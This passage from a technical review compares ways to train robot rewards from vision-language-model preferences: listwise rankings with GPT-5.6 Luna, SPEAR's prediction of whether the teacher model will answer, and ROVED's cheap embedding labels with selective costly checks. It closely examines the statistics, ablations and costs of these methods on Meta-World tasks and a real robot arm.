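| RL-VLM-F | 92 ± 5 | 39 ± 16 | 28 ± 12 |
| Oracle | 86 ± 10 | 100 ± 0 | 88 ± 8 |

No difference between Plackett-Luce and split rankings is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Katkuri and colleagues made nine comparisons, one for each combination of task and ranking length. Eight had p-values between 0.31 and 0.88. The ninth, Button Press with five images, had a p-value of 0.045, with Plackett-Luce reaching 26% and split rankings 7%. If there were no real differences, nine independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 37% of the time. The Holm correction accounts for this and raises the Button Press p-value to 0.405.

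Katkuri and colleagues nevertheless take the Button Press result as a sign that keeping the whole ranking can help when it contains many images. That seems optimistic, since split rankings averaged higher on the same task with three and four images. Across all nine combinations, Plackett-Luce averaged 52% and split rankings 54%.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a real difference between the methods. On Door Close with four images, for example, the gap varied so much from seed to seed that its average would have had to exceed about 50 percentage points to be statistically significant.

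Katkuri and colleagues also point out that at least one Plackett-Luce ranking length was competitive on every task. Picking the best length for each task gives the method three chances, while each pairwise method gets one. On Door Close, the best length scored 54%, against 39% for both pairwise methods. But if all three lengths had a true average of 39%, with standard errors of about 16 points, the best of the three would reach about 53% on average by luck. A user who can't try all three lengths has no good way to choose one from these results.

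Surprisingly, neither listwise method was clearly better than single-call pairs, even though ranking five images per call produced ten times as many implied preferences (7,280 per run). Luna also had to process 2.5 times as many images. Many of the extra preferences may have been guesses between similar images, and one mistake in a ranking can make several of them wrong. For example, if Luna puts the worst of five images first, four of the ten preferences are wrong.

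The gap between the VLM-based methods and the oracle is much larger. On Door Close and Button Press, the oracle scored 100% and 88%, while no method with VLM labels averaged more than 54%. The policy could evidently learn both tasks within 100,000 steps, so the lower scores were probably due to the learned rewards. It is unclear why this happened on these tasks and not on Drawer Open, where several methods matched the oracle.

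### One ranking per iteration

Katkuri and colleagues also tried sending only one query per iteration on Drawer Open, with three images per ranking. That took 182 calls per run, compared with 728 for single-call pairs and 1,456 for RL-VLM-F.

| Loss | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | 0% | 65% | 15% | 85% | 80% | 49% |
| Split rankings | 0% | 95% | 100% | 0% | 80% | 55% |

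With so few labels, some runs learned the task almost perfectly while others failed completely, depending on the random seed. Plackett-Luce averaged 49% success, well below the 89% for single-call pairs and 92% for RL-VLM-F, though with five seeds neither difference was statistically significant. Katkuri and colleagues note that Plackett-Luce matched or beat RL-VLM-F on two seeds with an eighth of the calls, but anyone training a single policy would run a real risk of failure.

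The 182 rankings imply 546 preferences, three quarters of the 728 supplied by the single-call pairs. But the rankings cover at most 546 different images, while the pairs can cover up to 1,456. This may partly explain why the rankings worked less well, since the reward model has to generalise to images it has never seen.

The choice of images may matter more than the number of calls. In a follow-up with three seeds, the program chose groups of images that showed different stages of the task instead of drawing them uniformly. Plackett-Luce's success rate on Drawer Open rose from 27% to 93% with this change, using one ranking of three images per iteration. On Door Close, also with varied groups, going from one ranking per iteration to five raised the average success rate from 25% to 62%, but one of the three seeds stayed at 10%.

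Making fewer calls saves little money with a model as cheap as Luna. OpenAI's documentation page for the model, *GPT-5.6 Luna*, describes it as roughly equivalent to the earlier "nano" models and lists a price of $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. OpenAI cut the price by about 80% at the end of July, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). At 2,000 input tokens per call, the input for 728 calls would cost about 29 cents. The savings would matter more with an expensive VLM or with budgets of tens of thousands of queries.

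### One call or two with a 2026 model

In 2024, *RL-VLM-F* found that a single call did worse than two on three of four tasks. With Luna, the second call brought no visible benefit. Single-call pairs reached 89%, 39% and 38% on the three tasks, and RL-VLM-F's two calls reached 92%, 39% and 28%.

Luna also had less help than the older VLM. With the single prompt from 2024, the older VLM had to describe each image before giving the label. Luna had to give only the ranking, and Katkuri and colleagues turned off Luna's reasoning. A cheap 2026 model can apparently compare two pictures of a drawer without first writing about them, at least when the prompt specifies what to look for.

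The two prompts also treat uncertainty differently, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the second call. RL-VLM-F let Luna answer −1 and discarded those pairs, while the single-call prompt forced a choice. If describing the images improved the labels, discarding pairs could have cancelled out the benefit by leaving too few labels. The results also vary too much to rule out a moderate benefit from the second call. On Button Press, the single call's lead of 10 points had a standard error of about 20.

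Katkuri and colleagues judged prompts by the success of the trained policies, which is an indirect measure. Checking the labels against the simulator, as Chen and colleagues did for older models, would give a clearer answer. Katkuri and colleagues suggest combining rankings with RL-VLM-F's separate analysis step. Given these results, turning on Luna's reasoning first would make sense, since that might provide the same benefit in a single call.

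### Cameras, grasping and smaller models

The method had a good chance of working on the three tasks, because Katkuri and colleagues chose tasks with a clearly visible result, made the robot transparent and tried various camera positions before they found tasks that worked. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a new task with an ordinary camera.

The VLMs had particular trouble with grasping tasks. None of the three tasks requires the robot to pick anything up, and all the objects are rigid. Ranking still images may be poorly suited to grasping anyway, since a gripper holding a cube firmly can look almost the same as one about to drop it.

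The method's performance also depends on which VLM is used. In preliminary tests with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics card, the success rate was 0% on Reach, one of Meta-World's simplest tasks, in which the arm only has to move its gripper to a target point. With another commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier version of the system reached 100% on CartPole using rankings of four images, with both the Plackett-Luce and the split loss, in one run each.

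## Choosing which comparisons to ask for: SPEAR

RL-VLM-F picks its image pairs at random, and in many pairs the drawer is equally closed in both images. *RL-VLM-F* ends by suggesting that later work look for queries that are both easy and informative. SPEAR, which Wu and colleagues posted in October 2026, does this by training an extra network to predict whether the VLM will answer a query. It also starts the agent with a reward function that a VLM writes. Both changes help, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from choosing better queries.

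### What an abstention costs

In simulation, SPEAR holds a feedback session every 10,000 steps and sends the VLM 40 pairs each time, so a run of a million steps uses 4,000 queries. It doesn't replace pairs on which the VLM abstains, so a session yields 18 labels if the VLM abstains on 55% of pairs and 28 if it abstains on 30%. Queries that yield no label take as long as the others, about 30 seconds each in Wu and colleagues' drawer-opening runs.

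To find out when VLMs abstain, Wu and colleagues took one demonstration of each of four Meta-World tasks and paired up frames that were close together or far apart. They showed the pairs to five open VLMs from the Qwen and InternVL families, with an added instruction to answer conservatively. The table gives the averages, and its last column follows from the other two:

| Frames apart | Abstentions | Correct when the VLM answers | Correct labels per 100 queries |
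|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 76% | 62% | 15 |
| 6–10 | 71% | 85% | 25 |
| 11–20 | 67% | 97% | 32 |
| 21–30 | 48% | 99% | 51 |
| Over 30 | 28% | Nearly 100% | 71 |

The last row covers only Drawer Open and Button Press, so the averages slightly exaggerate the trend. On those two tasks alone, abstentions fell from 69% to 28% and accuracy rose from 59% to nearly 100%.

Forcing the VLMs to answer wouldn't solve the problem. On the closest frames, 38% of their answers were wrong even though they could have declined, and forced answers would probably be wrong more often.

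The near-perfect accuracy on distant frames is less impressive than it looks, because the later frame in a successful demonstration nearly always shows more progress. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that any score that rises with time passes such a test. Passing is therefore little evidence that the score is accurate when progress stalls or reverses. Both happen often when an agent learns by trial and error, for example when it pulls the drawer open and then knocks it shut.

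Abstention may also miss some bad queries. When Liang and colleagues tested 27 robot reward models on real videos, none indicated that the camera view was missing the decisive detail. A VLM may likewise abstain from comparing two similar drawers but answer confidently when the robot's arm hides the handle.

### Predicting whether the VLM will answer

SPEAR scores candidate pairs and selects a batch as follows:

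1. Extract features from the two images. Some describe the scene as a whole and others describe small regions, because a drawer that moves by a centimetre changes only a small part of the picture.
2. Feed the features to a predictor, which outputs the probability $D$ that the VLM will answer. Earlier queries provide its training data, so an abstention is of some use after all.
3. Calibrate that probability by temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw output by a constant before turning it into a probability. A raw output of 3 means a probability of 95%, but dividing it by 2 lowers this to 82%.
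4. Compute the expected information gain $I$, which measures how much an answer would settle disagreements about the reward.
5. Multiply the two, and choose pairs that have high scores but differ from one another.

The formula for $I$ comes from Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. They called it BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. For an ensemble of $M$ reward networks, where network $m$ gives a probability $p_m$ that the second image is better, it is

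$$I = h\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} h(p_m)$$

Here $h$ is the entropy that entropy sampling uses, measured in bits. The first term is large when the ensemble's combined prediction is uncertain, and the second is small when each network's own prediction is confident. $I$ is therefore highest when the networks make confident predictions that disagree.

Suppose pair A shows a drawer open 2 cm and the same drawer open 3 cm, while pair B shows a shut drawer and a half-open one:

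| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the three networks | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 |
| Information gain $I$ | 0.35 bits | 0.20 bits |
| Probability of an answer $D$ | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Score $D \times I$ | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Pair A would give the reward model more information if the VLM answered, but the VLM will probably abstain, so pair B ranks higher. An abstention yields no preference label, so $D \times I$ is the expected information from the query.

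This still overrates pair A, because the formula assumes the VLM's answers are correct. If they are right only 62% of the time, as on the closest frames, an answer about pair A provides less than 0.02 bits of information. But the pairs that VLMs often decline to judge are also the ones they often get wrong, so a predictor trained on abstentions also helps the program avoid many wrong labels.

### Why information gain isn't enough

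People have trouble with near-identical options too. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. Asking whether a person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would halve the range of possible speeds if the person could see the difference. An older method, volume removal, can rate a choice between two identical movements as the best possible question. Bıyık and colleagues showed that choosing questions by information gain avoids this and tends to produce questions that people find easy.

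SPEAR needs a separate predictor because information gain favours easy questions only if the formula for the teacher's answers reflects what the teacher finds hard. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a teacher is unsure when two rewards are close. But a reward network may confidently assign different rewards to images that the VLM can't tell apart, and the formula then treats the question as easy.

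*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) had already trained a similar predictor with human teachers, using pairs of walking-robot movements that people had marked as indistinguishable. It compares movements from separately trained policies and gives each new policy extra reward for behaviour that is easy to distinguish from earlier behaviour. SPEAR uses its predictor only to choose queries, so favouring clear comparisons doesn't change the agent's objective.

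The last step, choosing pairs that differ from one another, is needed because SPEAR asks 40 questions before it updates the reward model. *BatchBALD* (2019) notes that BALD was designed to choose one question at a time, with retraining after each. The 40 highest-scoring pairs could all show nearly the same two images, so after the first few answers the rest would add little.

Wu and colleagues checked the predictor against recorded answers on Drawer Open. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an answer, 0 for an abstention), was 0.151. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25, so the predictor is useful but far from certain. Calibration improved the score from 0.161 to about 0.15. Whole-scene features alone scored 0.154, so Wu and colleagues' description of combining them with local features as critical seems too strong.

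SPEAR has no rule for when to stop asking for comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues derived one, which stops when even the best remaining question would provide too little information to justify asking it. RAPID, a method that Liang and colleagues describe briefly, stops once the learned reward has stabilised. Another option is to send doubtful pairs to a more reliable teacher, as *Reducing Oracle Feedback* does.

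### Image order and mixed-up details

Order bias and mixed-up details, both of which Wu and colleagues saw with RL-VLM-F's prompt, can cause bad labels that don't show up as abstentions. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) also reports that models changed their answers when the images were shuffled, even for questions where the order was irrelevant. The preferred position depends on the model. Ovis2 mostly chose the second drawer in Müller and Kudenko's test, while the small model Qwen3-VL-4B favoured the first image in Seo's *When the Judge Acts* (2026). Seo asked it to pick the best of three or four generated pictures for each of 300 prompts. It picked the first picture in 49% of calls, compared with 28% expected by chance, and reordering the pictures changed its choice for 60% of the prompts.

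One remedy for position bias is to ask again with the images in a different order and keep only the answers that stay the same. For the 4B model, Seo found that the kept choices were much better than random, while the rejected ones were slightly worse than random. But an 8B model had almost no position bias, and the filter mostly discarded good choices. Repeating every query also multiplies the number of calls, so it makes sense to test a model for position bias first.

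A separate problem is that details can leak between images. In *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed a model a picture of yellow tulips. The model described the picture correctly when it saw only that picture, but when a picture of red roses was added, it chose the caption "yellow tulips and red roses". The effect also appeared in newer and larger models, though its size varied.

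SPEAR prompts the VLM to analyse each segment separately before comparing them. Wu and colleagues report that this largely removes both problems, though their ablations don't isolate the prompt's effect on training.

Analyzing images separately may reduce accuracy. Park and colleagues had six models answer a question about each image in isolation and then combine the answers. Accuracy on a set of multi-image questions fell for all six, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropping from 51% to 38%. Many of these questions depend on relations between images, which matter less for deciding which of two drawers is further open. But separate descriptions of drawers open 2 cm and 3 cm may both read "slightly open", leaving the VLM with little basis for doing anything but abstaining.

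### A written reward to get started

Choosing comparisons better can't help early in training, when every image in the buffer may show a closed drawer. RL-VLM-F reduced this problem by starting the gripper next to the object.

SPEAR has a VLM write a reward function for the task, and the agent trains on this warm-up reward until its returns stop improving. The function can be crude, such as a reward for bringing the gripper closer to the handle. A reward model learned from preferences then replaces it. By then the stored images should show the task at many stages, so the VLM has different stages to compare.

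A policy that has just learned to reach the handle may keep repeating the same movement. SPEAR therefore mixes random exploration into the agent's behaviour, a technique Wu and colleagues call relay exploration. This keeps the images varied and gives the agent a chance to find a better strategy than the one the written reward led it to.

The warm-up reward brings back part of the problem that preference learning was meant to avoid. A reward based on distances requires the positions of the gripper and the object, and the VLM may write a bad formula. But a bad formula does less damage during warm-up than it would if the agent relied on it throughout training. CoRe, by contrast, keeps a reward written in code and uses the VLM's preferences to correct it.

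### Results on six tasks

Wu and colleagues tested SPEAR on six Meta-World tasks against four other methods. Text2Reward has a model write the whole reward function as code, and VLM-RM uses image-text similarity. PEBBLE learned from a scripted teacher and chose its queries by entropy, while RL-VLM-F used random pairs. SPEAR and RL-VLM-F had the same teacher, an open VLM called InternVL3-78B, and both showed it single images. The table gives the average success rate over five runs in the last tenth of training, in per cent:

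| Method | Drawer Open | Drawer Close | Button Press | Soccer | Door Close | Window Open | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 72 | 14.9 |
| Text2Reward | 35 | 96 | 54 | 9 | 100 | 88 | 63.4 |
| PEBBLE, scripted teacher | 10 | 88 | 41 | 91 | 73 | 5 | 51.4 |
| RL-VLM-F | 34 | 99 | 18 | 75 | 96 | 69 | 65.1 |
| SPEAR | 86 | 100 | 67 | 95 | 100 | 85 | 88.9 |

SPEAR's average is 23.8 percentage points above RL-VLM-F's. Drawer Open and Button Press account for about 70% of that lead, while both methods nearly always succeeded at closing the drawer and the door.

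SPEAR's lead on Drawer Open also depends on the test conditions. RL-VLM-F reached 34% in SPEAR's tests with up to 4,000 queries, one for every 250 steps, but 92% with 728 queries in Katkuri and colleagues' more favourable set-up. SPEAR might gain much less where random pairs already work well.

PEBBLE opened the drawer only 10% of the time and the window only 5%, even though its teacher answers every query and never contradicts the simulator's reward. Missing or wrong answers therefore can't explain these failures. Probably either the agent didn't find the right behaviour often enough, or PEBBLE's entropy-based selection chose unhelpful pairs.

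The written reward did about as well on average as RL-VLM-F, but it did well on different tasks. Text2Reward slightly outperformed SPEAR on Window Open, where Wu and colleagues found that a distance-based reward suited the task particularly well. On Soccer it succeeded only 9% of the time, compared with 95% for SPEAR. This supports starting with a written reward and finishing with preferences, although SPEAR's warm-up function may differ from those Text2Reward wrote.

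### Selection or warm-up?

The six-task comparison changes the queries and the early reward at the same time. The cleanest evidence on selection comes from a separate test on Drawer Open, in which Wu and colleagues turned off the warm-up reward and measured what each method needed to reach 30% success:

| | RL-VLM-F | SPEAR without warm-up reward |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,640 | 960 |
| Abstentions | 55.5% | 29.6% |
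| Usable labels | 729 | 676 |
| Environment steps | 410,000 | 240,000 |
| Time | 13.6 hours | 9.1 hours |

The fixed schedule determines the numbers of steps. SPEAR needed 41% fewer queries but only 7% fewer usable labels. On this task, selection helped mainly because a larger share of queries produced usable labels. A label from a selected pair seems to have been only slightly more useful than one from a random pair.

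The times almost exactly match the combined time for VLM calls and predictor training. Training the predictor took 114.5 seconds per session, or about 46 minutes over 24 sessions. When each query takes 30 seconds, the predictor saves more time than its training takes. If queries took less than about four seconds, random pairs would have been faster by this measure, though they would still have required 70% more calls. On a real robot, the 170,000 steps saved would matter far more than the time spent on VLM calls.

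Wu and colleagues' ablations, also on Drawer Open, suggest a larger benefit from selection. To avoid the cost of VLM calls, they used a simulated teacher that abstains and makes mistakes at random. They fitted its error and abstention rates to the results of the five-VLM test, using the difference in the simulator's reward as a proxy for how different two images look.

| What was varied | Version | Success halfway | Success at the end |
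|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of pairs | Random | 1% | 14% |
| | Information gain only | 3% | 21% |
| | Probability of an answer only | 22% | 70% |
| | Both | 58% | 81% |
| Exploration | Neither aid | 2% | 25% |
| | Relay exploration only | 26% | 74% |
| | Warm-up reward only | 40% | 67% |
| | Both | 93% | 88% |

Predicting whether the teacher would give a clear answer mattered more than information gain. Adding information gain sped up learning, but the 11-point improvement at the end of training is small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 13 and 24 points). The warm-up reward also mainly sped up learning. Adding it to relay exploration raised success by 67 points halfway through training and by 15 points at the end.

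The simulated teacher probably makes the selection method look better than it would with a real VLM. Its chance of answering depends only on the difference in reward between the two images, which follows the pattern SPEAR is designed to exploit. It also has no position bias. Meta-World's drawer reward gives half its points for bringing the gripper to the handle, so the simulated teacher can easily compare two shut drawers if the gripper is closer in one image. A real VLM judging how far the drawer is open might well abstain. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that using reward differences this way is a rough approximation.

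The ablations don't clearly show how much each component contributes either. The full method reached 58% halfway through training in one experiment and 93% in the other, so the conditions probably differed. Separating the effects would require running RL-VLM-F with SPEAR's warm-up reward and relay exploration, and SPEAR without them, both with a real VLM and on all six tasks.

On current evidence, better selection saves perhaps 40% of the queries on a task where the VLM often abstains. It probably doesn't explain most of the 52-point lead on Drawer Open, because a teacher that never abstained did so badly there. The warm-up reward and the extra exploration probably contributed at least as much as better selection did.

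### Learning on a real robot

Wu and colleagues also ran SPEAR on one arm of a Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels, with a fixed camera at the side. The arm learned by trial and error without starting from a policy trained in simulation. The teacher was Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which is small enough to run on a local workstation.

Feedback was more frequent than in simulation. After every ten episodes of 50 steps, the program requested 20 comparisons, or one for every 25 steps.

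| Task | Steps until the policy converged | Comparisons | Manual resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 18,200 | 720 | 364 |
| Open a window | 16,600 | 660 | 332 |
| Push a ball | 12,600 | 500 | 252 |

This is stronger evidence of practicality than ERL-VLM's robot experiment, in which the policy learned only from recorded demonstrations. It is still limited evidence about SPEAR itself, because Wu and colleagues report when the policies converged but not how often they succeeded, and they didn't run another method on the robot for comparison.

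The main danger was that the arm would push too hard, for example against a handle. Wu and colleagues confined the arm to a safe region and limited each movement to 2 cm. They also subtracted a small amount of reward whenever an obstacle kept the arm from completing a movement, so part of the reward was still written by hand.

The VLM saved little human time. At the three to five seconds per label that Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed, a person could have made the 720 drawer comparisons in an hour or less. The arm's movements and pauses took about five and a half hours, and someone had to be there for the resets. *Human guided online reward adaptation for real robot arm manipulation* (2026) uses interaction with the person already present to adapt a pretrained VLM-based reward during training.

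## Cheap labels first, costly labels when in doubt: ROVED

SPEAR saves VLM calls by choosing pairs that the VLM can judge, while ROVED saves them by using a cheaper model first. An embedding model labels every pair of segments in milliseconds, and a more expensive teacher (a person or a large VLM) labels only some of the pairs whose first label looks doubtful.

ROVED comes from *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* by Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026). A year earlier, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, had described a forerunner called PrefVLM. The core method barely changed between the two, but ROVED sends on more pairs and has broader tests:

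| | PrefVLM, February 2025 | ROVED, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Costly teacher | A person | A person or a large VLM |
| Largest share of a batch sent on | 5% | 25% |
| Meta-World tasks | 5 | 8 |
| Costly labels saved, compared with PEBBLE | 50% | 50–80% |
| Saved when reusing an adapted embedding model | 75% | 75–90% |

### A label from a similarity score

The embedding model is LIV, which works like CLIP but was made for robot control. It scores how well each image in a 50-step segment matches the task description, and the segment with the higher total is labeled as preferred. The descriptions come directly from Meta-World, for example "Push and close a drawer".

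Such scores are poor rewards on their own. In *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm was supposed to open a door. It moved its gripper to where it should be once the door is open, without touching the handle, and got stuck there.

A comparison requires less accuracy from the embedding model, because only the order of the two totals matters and adding up 50 scores evens out some of the noise. But an error like the one at the door affects every image in the same way, so adding up scores doesn't remove it. PEBBLE failed to learn the tasks when Ghosh and colleagues trained it on the embedding model's labels alone.

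### Keep, flip or send on

ROVED sorts the cheap labels with a filter from *RIME*, which was designed to handle occasional wrong labels from people. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes, so a label that poorly matches the reward model's predictions is more likely to be wrong.

The filter measures the fit with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A preference label puts all its weight on one segment, so the divergence equals the label's Bradley-Terry loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the reward model gives to that label.

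Suppose the embedding model prefers clip A to clip B, and the lower threshold is currently 0.97:

| Reward model's probability for A | Divergence | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.5 | Kept |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | May go to the costly teacher |
| 0.0005 | 7.6 | Flipped, so that B is preferred |

The upper threshold is always $3\ln 10 \approx 6.9$. Since $e^{-3\ln 10} = 0.001$, the filter flips a label only if the reward model gives it a probability below one in a thousand.

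That is less cautious than it sounds, because the probability depends on the total reward over 50 steps. A gap of 6.9 between two totals is only 0.14 per step, on a scale from −1 to 1. A small difference in average reward can therefore bring the reward model's predicted probability for a pair close to 0 or 1.

The lower threshold changes during training:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t s$$

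Here $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels accepted at the last update, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the divergences. ROVED sets $\alpha$ to 0.5 and lowers $\beta_t$ from 3 to 1, so the filter tolerates more mismatch early in training.

The first two terms come from a short proof. If the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$, the reward model gives the right answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$ and the wrong one at most $1-e^{-\rho}$. A wrong label therefore has a loss of at least $-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})$, which is roughly $-\ln\rho + \rho/2$. For example, if the loss on every correct label is at most 0.5, the loss on every wrong label is at least 0.93.

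The weak point is the assumption about $\rho$. The bound separates wrong labels from correct ones only if $\rho$ is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, that is, only if the reward model already ranks the better segment higher in every correctly labelled pair. In practice, the program also measures $\rho$ on labels that the filter accepted earlier, some of which may be wrong.

### Which pairs count as doubtful

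In RIME's experiments with 30% wrong labels, the lower threshold settled at 0.97 on a walking task and 0.71 on Button Press, which correspond to label probabilities of 0.38 and 0.49. If the reward model assigns both segments an equal probability of being better, the divergence is 0.69. This is below both thresholds, so the filter keeps the label.

ROVED uses the same settings, so its threshold probably ends up in a similar range. If so, the costly teacher mostly sees pairs on which the embedding model and the reward model disagree. Entropy sampling would instead pick pairs on which the reward model is unsure. ROVED accepts the embedding model's label for those pairs without a check, which is fine if the embedding model is usually right about them.

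Only some pairs in the middle band go to the costly teacher. The rest stay in storage and don't train the reward model for now. According to Ghosh and colleagues' pseudocode for PrefVLM, the program re-sorts all stored labels each time it updates the reward model, so it may later keep or flip a label it now sets aside.

### When the reward model is wrong

The filter gives a strong prediction from the reward model priority over the embedding model's label. Suppose the reward model has learned the mistake from the door task and gives a high reward whenever the gripper is near its final position. The embedding model correctly labels a clip of the arm pulling the handle as better than a clip of the arm hovering at the final position. If the reward model gives that label a probability of 0.0005, the filter flips it, and the next update reinforces the mistake.

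In *RIME*'s experiments with 30% wrong labels, flipping raised the success rate on Button Press from 51% to 80%, though results varied widely across the five runs. The full method also beat mean absolute error, ERL-VLM's remedy for wrong labels, on all four tasks in the comparison. But on the walking task, RIME failed when 45% of labels were wrong, even with ten times as many labels.

The errors in those tests were random, while an embedding model's errors depend on what the images show. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tested RIME with scripted teachers whose errors fell on particular kinds of pairs. In one case, 40% of labels were wrong, and the errors fell on the pairs that the reward model was least able to separate. A simulated running robot got a return of about 2, compared with 309 when the same share of labels was wrong at random.

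The same experiments compared RIME with three methods that have no filter. RIME came first in 6% of the settings on the running task, and in 37% and 44% on two walking tasks. If all four methods were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time, so RIME did worse than that on the running task and better on the walking tasks.

Which labels are wrong matters as much as how many are wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small VLM, got 46% of CartPole labels wrong, yet the agent did far better than with the same share of random errors. Most of the mistakes were on nearly identical images, for which the correct rewards are nearly equal anyway. An embedding model makes a more harmful mistake when it rewards an agent for hovering beside a closed door.

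Ghosh and colleagues tested the filter on the embedding model's labels without any human labels and found no significant improvement. They conclude that the filter amplified the errors. The reward model had learned from bad labels, so the labels that matched its predictions were often bad too.

A similar problem affects SURF, a method in which the reward model labels extra pairs for its own training. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave SURF ten trusted labels for a simulated hopping robot. It scored 9, while a method that used only the ten labels scored 37. They attribute the lower score to confirmation bias, in which a model trains on its own mistakes.

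The costly labels can break this loop, but only for the pairs ROVED sends to the costly teacher. ROVED also keeps the same flip threshold throughout training, even at the start, when the reward model is least reliable. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a method for training language models on unreliable preferences, gives early corrections less weight. In one test, the first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of the total weight given to corrections. ROVED could similarly limit early flips, or send a few flipped pairs to the costly teacher to check how often the flips are right.

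### Adapting the embedding model

ROVED also uses the costly labels to improve the embedding model. It leaves the two large encoders unchanged and adds a small two-layer network on top of each, $G_L$ for text and $G_I$ for images. The score for an image $o_t$ and a task description $l$ becomes

$$r_t = \cos\big(G_L(F_L(l)),\ G_I(F_I(o_t))\big)$$

where $F_L$ and $F_I$ are the original encoders. The added networks train on the costly labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, just as the reward model does.

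FuRL had already put two small trainable networks on top of a frozen embedding model. It trained these networks to score images from successful episodes above images from failed ones. This requires a signal that marks when the task has succeeded, which preference labels make unnecessary.

A few hundred labels are not much to learn from, so ROVED adds a second loss that needs no teacher. Given the embeddings of two consecutive images, a small network $f$ has to predict the action the robot took between them:

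$$\big\lVert f\big(G_I(F_I(o_t)),\,G_I(F_I(o_{t+1}))\big) - a_t \big\rVert^2$$

Every step in the replay buffer provides a training example. Predicting the action requires the adapted embedding to retain small changes in the arm's position that a general image model might not capture.

When Ghosh and colleagues removed the action-prediction loss, the success rate rose at first and then fell, whereas performance stayed stable with the loss included. The costly labels compare segments from an early policy that performs poorly. As the policy improves, the embedding model has to evaluate behaviour unlike anything in those labels, and it becomes less accurate. The success rate also rose and then fell when they did not adapt the embedding model.

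Ghosh and colleagues say the loss helps because it lets the embedding model adapt as behaviour changes. However, PrefVLM's pseudocode updates the added networks only while the budget for costly labels lasts. If ROVED does the same, the loss can't keep adapting the model once the budget runs out. It more likely helps by teaching the networks features that still work on later behaviour.

### The schedule

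The agent takes 1,000 random steps and then explores for 5,000 more, as in PEBBLE. The costly teacher provides 250 labels, which train both the reward model and the embedding model's added networks. Every 3,000 steps after that, the program draws 128 pairs, has the embedding model label all of them, and sends at most 32 doubtful pairs to the costly teacher. After each reward model update, the program relabels the replay buffer.

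At the full rate, a budget of 1,000 costly labels lasts for 24 sessions, or 72,000 steps. The embedding model then supplies all new labels until the total reaches 30,000. In such a run, 29 of every 30 labels collected come from the embedding model, although the filter keeps some of these out of training.

### Savings on eight tasks

Ghosh and colleagues tested opening and closing a door, a drawer and a window, pressing a button, and sweeping an object into a hole, with five runs per task. The project page for *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* gives the number of costly labels for four of the tasks:

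| Task | ROVED | PEBBLE with similar performance | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Close | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Window Close | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Button Press | 1,500 | 4,000 | 63% |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 25,000 | 80% |

On Sweep Into, the saving was about two thirds. ROVED also outperformed SURF and MRN, another method designed to need fewer labels, when all three had the same number of costly labels.

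The 50% savings are less certain than the larger ones. PEBBLE could also close the door and the window with 1,000 labels, but it was inefficient with the door and needed several attempts with the window. On Drawer Open, PEBBLE learned a worse policy from 15,000 labels than ROVED did from 5,000.

It isn't clear how much of the saving comes from choosing which pairs to send to the costly teacher. In one ablation that sent random pairs instead, ROVED did worse but could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of costly labels. That ablation also removed the filter, so wrong cheap labels reached the reward model. A fairer test would keep the filter and randomise only which pairs go to the costly teacher.

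### Who the costly teacher was

Ghosh and colleagues call the source of the costly labels an oracle but don't say who or what it was in the main tests. It was almost certainly a scripted teacher standing in for a person, because a person taking three to five seconds per label would need 21 to 35 hours to give the 25,000 labels for just one of PEBBLE's five runs on Drawer Open.

Wu and colleagues call such scripted teachers unrealistic. A scripted teacher can answer every doubtful pair correctly, while a person or VLM may find the same pairs hard. Unlike SPEAR, ROVED does not predict abstentions, so it may spend costly queries on pairs that nobody can judge.

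People can also be much less reliable than the word "oracle" suggests. In *RIME*, five students without robotics training labeled clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function written by experts. RIME filtered these labels and learned the backflip from 100 of them. PrefVLM's pseudocode never filters the oracle labels, so it would train both the reward model and the embedding model on errors like these.

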